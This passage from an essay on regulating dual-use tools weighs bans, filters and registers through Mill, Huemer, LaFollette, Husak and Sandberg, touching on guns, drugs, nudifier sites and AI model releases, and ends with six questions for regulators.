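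The ranking can reverse when honest users have a good substitute. If they can buy a redesigned product with 90 per cent of the old one's value, the ban costs them only $1 million. Even if half the misusers switch to something equally harmful, the ban nets $9 million, more than either filter could. This is roughly the best case for banning convertible pistols.

These figures exclude the cost of running a filter or enforcing a ban. Anderljung and Hazell point out that when misuse could do enormous harm, it is worth paying more to design a well-targeted measure.

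### Mill's register of poisons

Some objections to restriction would remain even if regulators had perfect figures. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill used the sale of poisons to examine how far a government may limit freedom to prevent crime. He agreed that governments may act before a crime happens, but he thought this power much easier to abuse than the power to punish, because officials could fairly describe nearly any legitimate activity as making some crime easier.

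Mill wrote that it would be right to ban poisons if people bought them only to commit murder, but people also need them for useful purposes, and a ban would affect those buyers too. He accepted compulsory warning labels, reasoning that any buyer would want to know that a product is poisonous. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because he thought it would make poisons always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses.

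Mill preferred a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and exactly what the buyer bought. The seller would also ask what it was for, and a buyer without a prescription might need a witness. Mill called such records "preappointed evidence", Jeremy Bentham's term for records that people make in advance in case of a later dispute. The register would delay honest buyers by a few minutes and make poisoners much easier to catch.

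Anderljung and Hazell similarly favour measures that hardly affect users but make the later stages work better, such as invisible watermarks in AI-generated images or a log of the molecules designed by a drug-discovery service. The partial phone number that an AirTag shows its finder serves a similar purpose.

Registration works well for poisons partly because the buyer usually uses them up. A pistol lasts for decades and may be stolen or resold several times, and copies of an open AI model can spread unrecorded. Registration also deters only people who fear being caught, and tracing the buyer after a nerve-gas attack would do little for the victims.

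Mill also objected to using price as a deterrent. He wrote of taxes on alcohol that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who can't afford the higher price. The same objection applies to laws that remove the cheapest handguns from sale. Mill was less protective of sellers who profit from misuse. He thought alcohol dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness justified restrictions that would otherwise violate liberty. His reasoning would probably also cover sellers of sweet-flavoured nitrous oxide.

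### Huemer on the right to a gun

In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that banning private guns would be wrong even if the ban prevented more deaths than it caused. He believes people have a *prima facie* right to own a gun, meaning an important right that a strong enough reason can still override. Doing wrong with a gun requires a decision separate from owning one, and governments don't normally prohibit things just because they make wrongdoing easier.

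Huemer's main argument uses an imaginary case. A killer breaks into a house where the victim keeps a gun by the bed. An accomplice runs off with the gun, so the killer can stab the victim to death. The accomplice hasn't killed anybody but has done something about as bad. Huemer thinks a government that confiscates guns does the same to people who would have used them in self-defense.

The argument then relies on most people's view that a judge shouldn't sentence an innocent defendant to death, even to prevent a riot that would kill several people. Huemer concludes that a government shouldn't disarm people when it can predict that some of them will die as a result, even if disarming them prevents several times as many killings.

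Suppose a ban would prevent 3,000 killings a year but lead to the deaths of 1,000 people who would have defended themselves. The ban would save 2,000 lives on balance, but Huemer would still reject it. In the worked example, a regulator who shared his view would require a score well above 1. If the threshold were 10, the ban would fail and both filters would pass. The score is therefore useful to anyone who thinks harming innocent people is worse than failing to protect them, though it is a poor measure of the total gain.

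In *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*, Crummett and Swenson call this one of the strongest arguments against gun control. An obvious reply is that the accomplice disarms only the victim, whereas a ban is meant to disarm killers too. The philosophers Nicholas Dixon and Jeff McMahan argue that a ban that makes everybody safer violates nobody's right of self-defence, because the purpose of that right is safety.

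In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, Huemer answers that a ban wouldn't make everybody safer. A woman whose violent ex-husband is 70 pounds heavier than she is would be at his mercy if neither of them had a gun. Huemer thinks the government isn't excused by not knowing who these women are. A sheriff who frames an innocent person does just as much wrong if he chooses the person by picking a licence plate without knowing whose it is.

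Huemer's example shows that a gun ban could seriously wrong some people, but not that it would be close to murder. Seat belt laws occasionally leave someone trapped in a burning car, and hardly anyone compares the legislators to murderers. Huemer could reply that seat belts lower each driver's overall risk, while a gun ban wouldn't lower the risk to the woman in his example. But a ban that let people under a specific threat keep a gun would answer much of that objection.

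Huemer's argument is also aimed at a complete ban. It is much weaker against a law that leaves people with an equally good means of defence, such as a ban on one trigger design.

### LaFollette's alternative to a ban

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (2000), in the journal *Ethics*, denies that gun ownership is a fundamental right. He argues that free speech is part of living well, whatever a person's goals are, while a gun is only a means to safety, and not every means to something important is a fundamental right. But he thinks people have a fundamental right to be left alone as long as they don't harm others. He derives a weaker right to own guns from that right, so he holds that the government still needs good evidence before it restricts them.

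LaFollette calls guns "inherently dangerous", meaning that we can predict from their design alone that they will cause harm. Cars also kill many people, but manufacturers have made them much safer without making them worse at transport. LaFollette thinks gun makers redesign their products to be better at causing harm. The new Glock pistols are a partial exception if they are harder to convert. Regulators have a reason to look closely at a product that is inherently dangerous, but the label doesn't measure how much harm the product does, and cars may well do more harm than guns.

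LaFollette recommends treating handguns somewhat like dynamite. Dynamite owners are liable for any harm it causes, even if they weren't careless. Handgun owners would be liable in the same way, even if a thief stole the gun, and could buy insurance to cover the cost. Suppose a state has a million handguns and criminals use them to kill 40 people a year. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, insurance would cost at least $400 a year for each gun. That would encourage owners to lock up their guns, but by Mill's reasoning it would be a prohibition for anyone who couldn't afford the insurance.

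Huemer and LaFollette also disagree about the evidence. LaFollette cites a study of guns kept at home, which found 1.3 accidental deaths, 4.5 criminal homicides and 37 suicides for every killing in self-protection. Huemer objects that people usually defend themselves with a gun without killing anyone, and that the suicides shouldn't count. Leaving out the suicides reduces the ratio from about 43 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

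Huemer relies more on a survey that implied 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year. LaFollette had already criticised this estimate because only about 50 of the 5,000 households surveyed, or 1 per cent, reported a defensive use. If one in 200 of the households that hadn't used a gun defensively said they had, about half of the 50 reports would be false and the true figure would be about half the estimate.

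In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, Huemer calls the evidence inconclusive on most of these questions. McMahan objects in Practical Ethics, an Oxford publication, that the usual statistics can't show what would happen if nobody had guns. At most, they show what happens when cooperative people give up their guns and determined criminals keep theirs.

### Husak on drugs, guns and possession

In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), the legal philosopher Douglas Husak examines crimes that don't always cause harm. Theft always harms somebody, but possessing a drug or a gun usually doesn't. Husak thinks there is little point in requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt if the government can make almost anything a crime.

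Husak doesn't think costs and benefits can settle which acts should be crimes. Few people would want to legalise domestic violence even if penalties for it turned out to be counterproductive. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Husak argues that the criminal law should punish only conduct that violates other people's rights, which means wronging them and damaging their interests.

By this standard, it is harder to justify punishing someone for taking a drug than for carrying a gun, because a drug mostly harms the person who takes it. Husak (2000), in *Liberal Neutrality, Autonomy, and Drug Prohibitions*, doubts that liberals can justify punishing recreational drug use at all. Mill similarly thought that an adult who risks only their own safety should be warned and then left free to choose. He made an exception for people in a state that prevents clear thinking, which might cover severe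 dependence.

Drug and gun possession laws both punish everyone who has the item because some of them will do harm with it. The Rutgers Gun Violence Research Center reports that Husak is especially interested in how the two compare, particularly in their enforcement. Levin (2016) argues in *Guns and Drugs* that common criticisms of the war on drugs, including its unequal effects by race and class and the power it gives to police and prosecutors, apply in much the same way to gun-possession crimes.

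This is awkward for people who want to legalise drugs but imprison people for having guns, and for people who want the opposite. They could still defend treating the two differently. For instance, guns endanger other people more than drugs do, but some owners need one for protection. But they can't consistently use an argument against one law and ignore it when it applies equally well to the other.

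Husak's principles concern punishment, so they leave governments much freer to regulate products than to punish people. The FDA's request that Endo withdraw Opana ER, for example, punished nobody for having the pills. Britain's law against possessing nitrous oxide in order to inhale it punishes people for risking mainly their own health, which is much harder to justify than a ban on selling flavoured canisters. Canada's final law on car-theft devices fits the principles well because prosecutors must prove that the accused meant to steal a vehicle.

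### Whether a ban would work

Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews past attempts to ban technologies and finds that none completely prevented their use. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people strongly want something that is cheap and easy to hide. Recreational drugs are still widely available after decades of prohibition, whereas the bans on human cloning have held mainly because so few people want it.

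Governments can sometimes ban a technology before anyone has used it. In 1995 they agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people, and they have largely kept to the agreement. Governments can also restrict payments instead of the technology itself. An American law of 2006 stopped banks from processing payments to gambling websites. Some people got around it, but the law kept the American market from growing. Cutting off payments to nudifier websites might have a similar effect.

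Sandberg also observes that bans affect research and business more than crime, because researchers and companies usually work openly and obey the law, while criminals are already breaking it. This is a serious objection to banning tools that defenders need.

The more harm a single violation can do, the more it matters that a ban is imperfect. A law that stops most teenagers from using nudifiers does a lot of good even if some of them find another website. With a weapon that could kill millions, even one failure might be unacceptable. Sandberg thinks we were lucky that nuclear weapons need rare materials and huge plants. If somebody had found a way to start a chain reaction with household ingredients, a ban would probably not have held for long. Sandberg therefore recommends speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones, which is similar to Toner's plan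 for using the adaptation buffer.

### Who bears the burden of proof

When nobody can tell whether a restriction would do more good than harm, the decision depends on who has to prove their case. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and anyone who wants to add a handgun to Maryland's list has to show that it belongs there. But in the Glock case, Connecticut had to justify its ban.

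Huemer thinks a gun ban is unjustified when the evidence is unclear, because the presumption should be against violating rights. *Against Gun Bans and Restrictive Licensing* goes further and defends fairly permissive gun laws as the default, even if guns do more harm than good overall. LaFollette takes nearly the opposite view, that moderate evidence may be enough to justify restriction when the possible harm is grave and widespread.

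According to a book review in Mises Wire, the philosopher Lester Hunt distinguishes risks that a particular person or company imposes from risks that a whole group, such as gun owners, imposes on the population. Hunt thinks the second kind doesn't justify coercion, because coercion would penalise some people for what others do.

LaFollette compares gun ownership to drunk driving. Most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone, but allowing everyone to drive drunk would certainly kill people, so governments prohibit it for everyone. The comparison is imperfect because every drunk driver adds to the danger, whereas someone who keeps a gun in a safe may add almost nothing.

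Huemer and Hunt both make exceptions for catastrophes. Huemer would allow a sheriff to frame an innocent person to prevent a third world war, and Hunt might allow restrictions if society were collapsing. So people who disagree about restricting handguns might agree about restricting a tool that could start a pandemic, if they agreed on how likely it was to start one.

Such estimates vary enormously. Suppose a tool could help someone kill ten million people, and experts put the yearly chance of this between one in a million and one in a thousand. The expected number of deaths is then between 10 and 10,000 a year. The *precautionary principle* allows a government to act against a serious threat before anyone has proved that it is real. But a government that always acted on the highest estimate would ban many useful technologies.

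Precaution can also support either side. Withholding an AI model that finds software flaws might prevent an attack on a hospital, or it might prevent the hospital from finding the flaw first. A better argument for caution is that some mistakes are irreversible. If a company delays a model for six months and the danger turns out to be small, people lose six months of benefits, but the company can't take back published weights if the danger turns out to be large.

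Developers who have to prove that their products are safe enough need a standard they can meet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that AI developers prepare a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. A developer might show that its model fails at tasks chosen to resemble the dangerous ones, or that safeguards such as vetting users reduce the risk enough. Somebody still has to decide what risk is tolerable, and a company that profits from the release shouldn't be the only judge.

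### The criteria as questions

A regulator could consider the criteria in roughly this order:

1. How much harm does the tool add to what people would do without it? Canada's original plan to ban the Flipper Zero did badly here, because there was little evidence that car thieves were using it. Reasonable people differ on whether to count harm that adults do to themselves.
2. Could punishment, warnings or a register prevent most of that harm? If so, they are usually better than restricting the tool. They aren't enough when a single misuse could kill thousands of people. People also differ on how much privacy a register is worth.
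3. What is the narrowest restriction that would prevent most of the remaining harm? This is often a change to one feature. A nudifier has so few good uses that a ban is simpler. Regulators should compare the options by net gain as well as by targetedness.
4. What would misusers and honest users switch to, and could anyone enforce the restriction? The American limits on exporting encryption did badly here because careful criminals could get PGP. This is a question of fact, but researchers may still disagree after years of study, as they do about OxyContin.
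5. Would the restriction take away something people have a right to, such as a means of defending themselves? Anyone who thinks so will want it to prevent many times more harm than it causes. Huemer and LaFollette would probably still disagree about this if they had perfect data.
6. If the answers are still uncertain, who has to prove their case? For ordinary harms, it seems fair to leave the burden with the government. For harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible, there is a good argument for moving it to whoever wants to release the tool. People differ most on how likely a catastrophe has to be before the burden moves.
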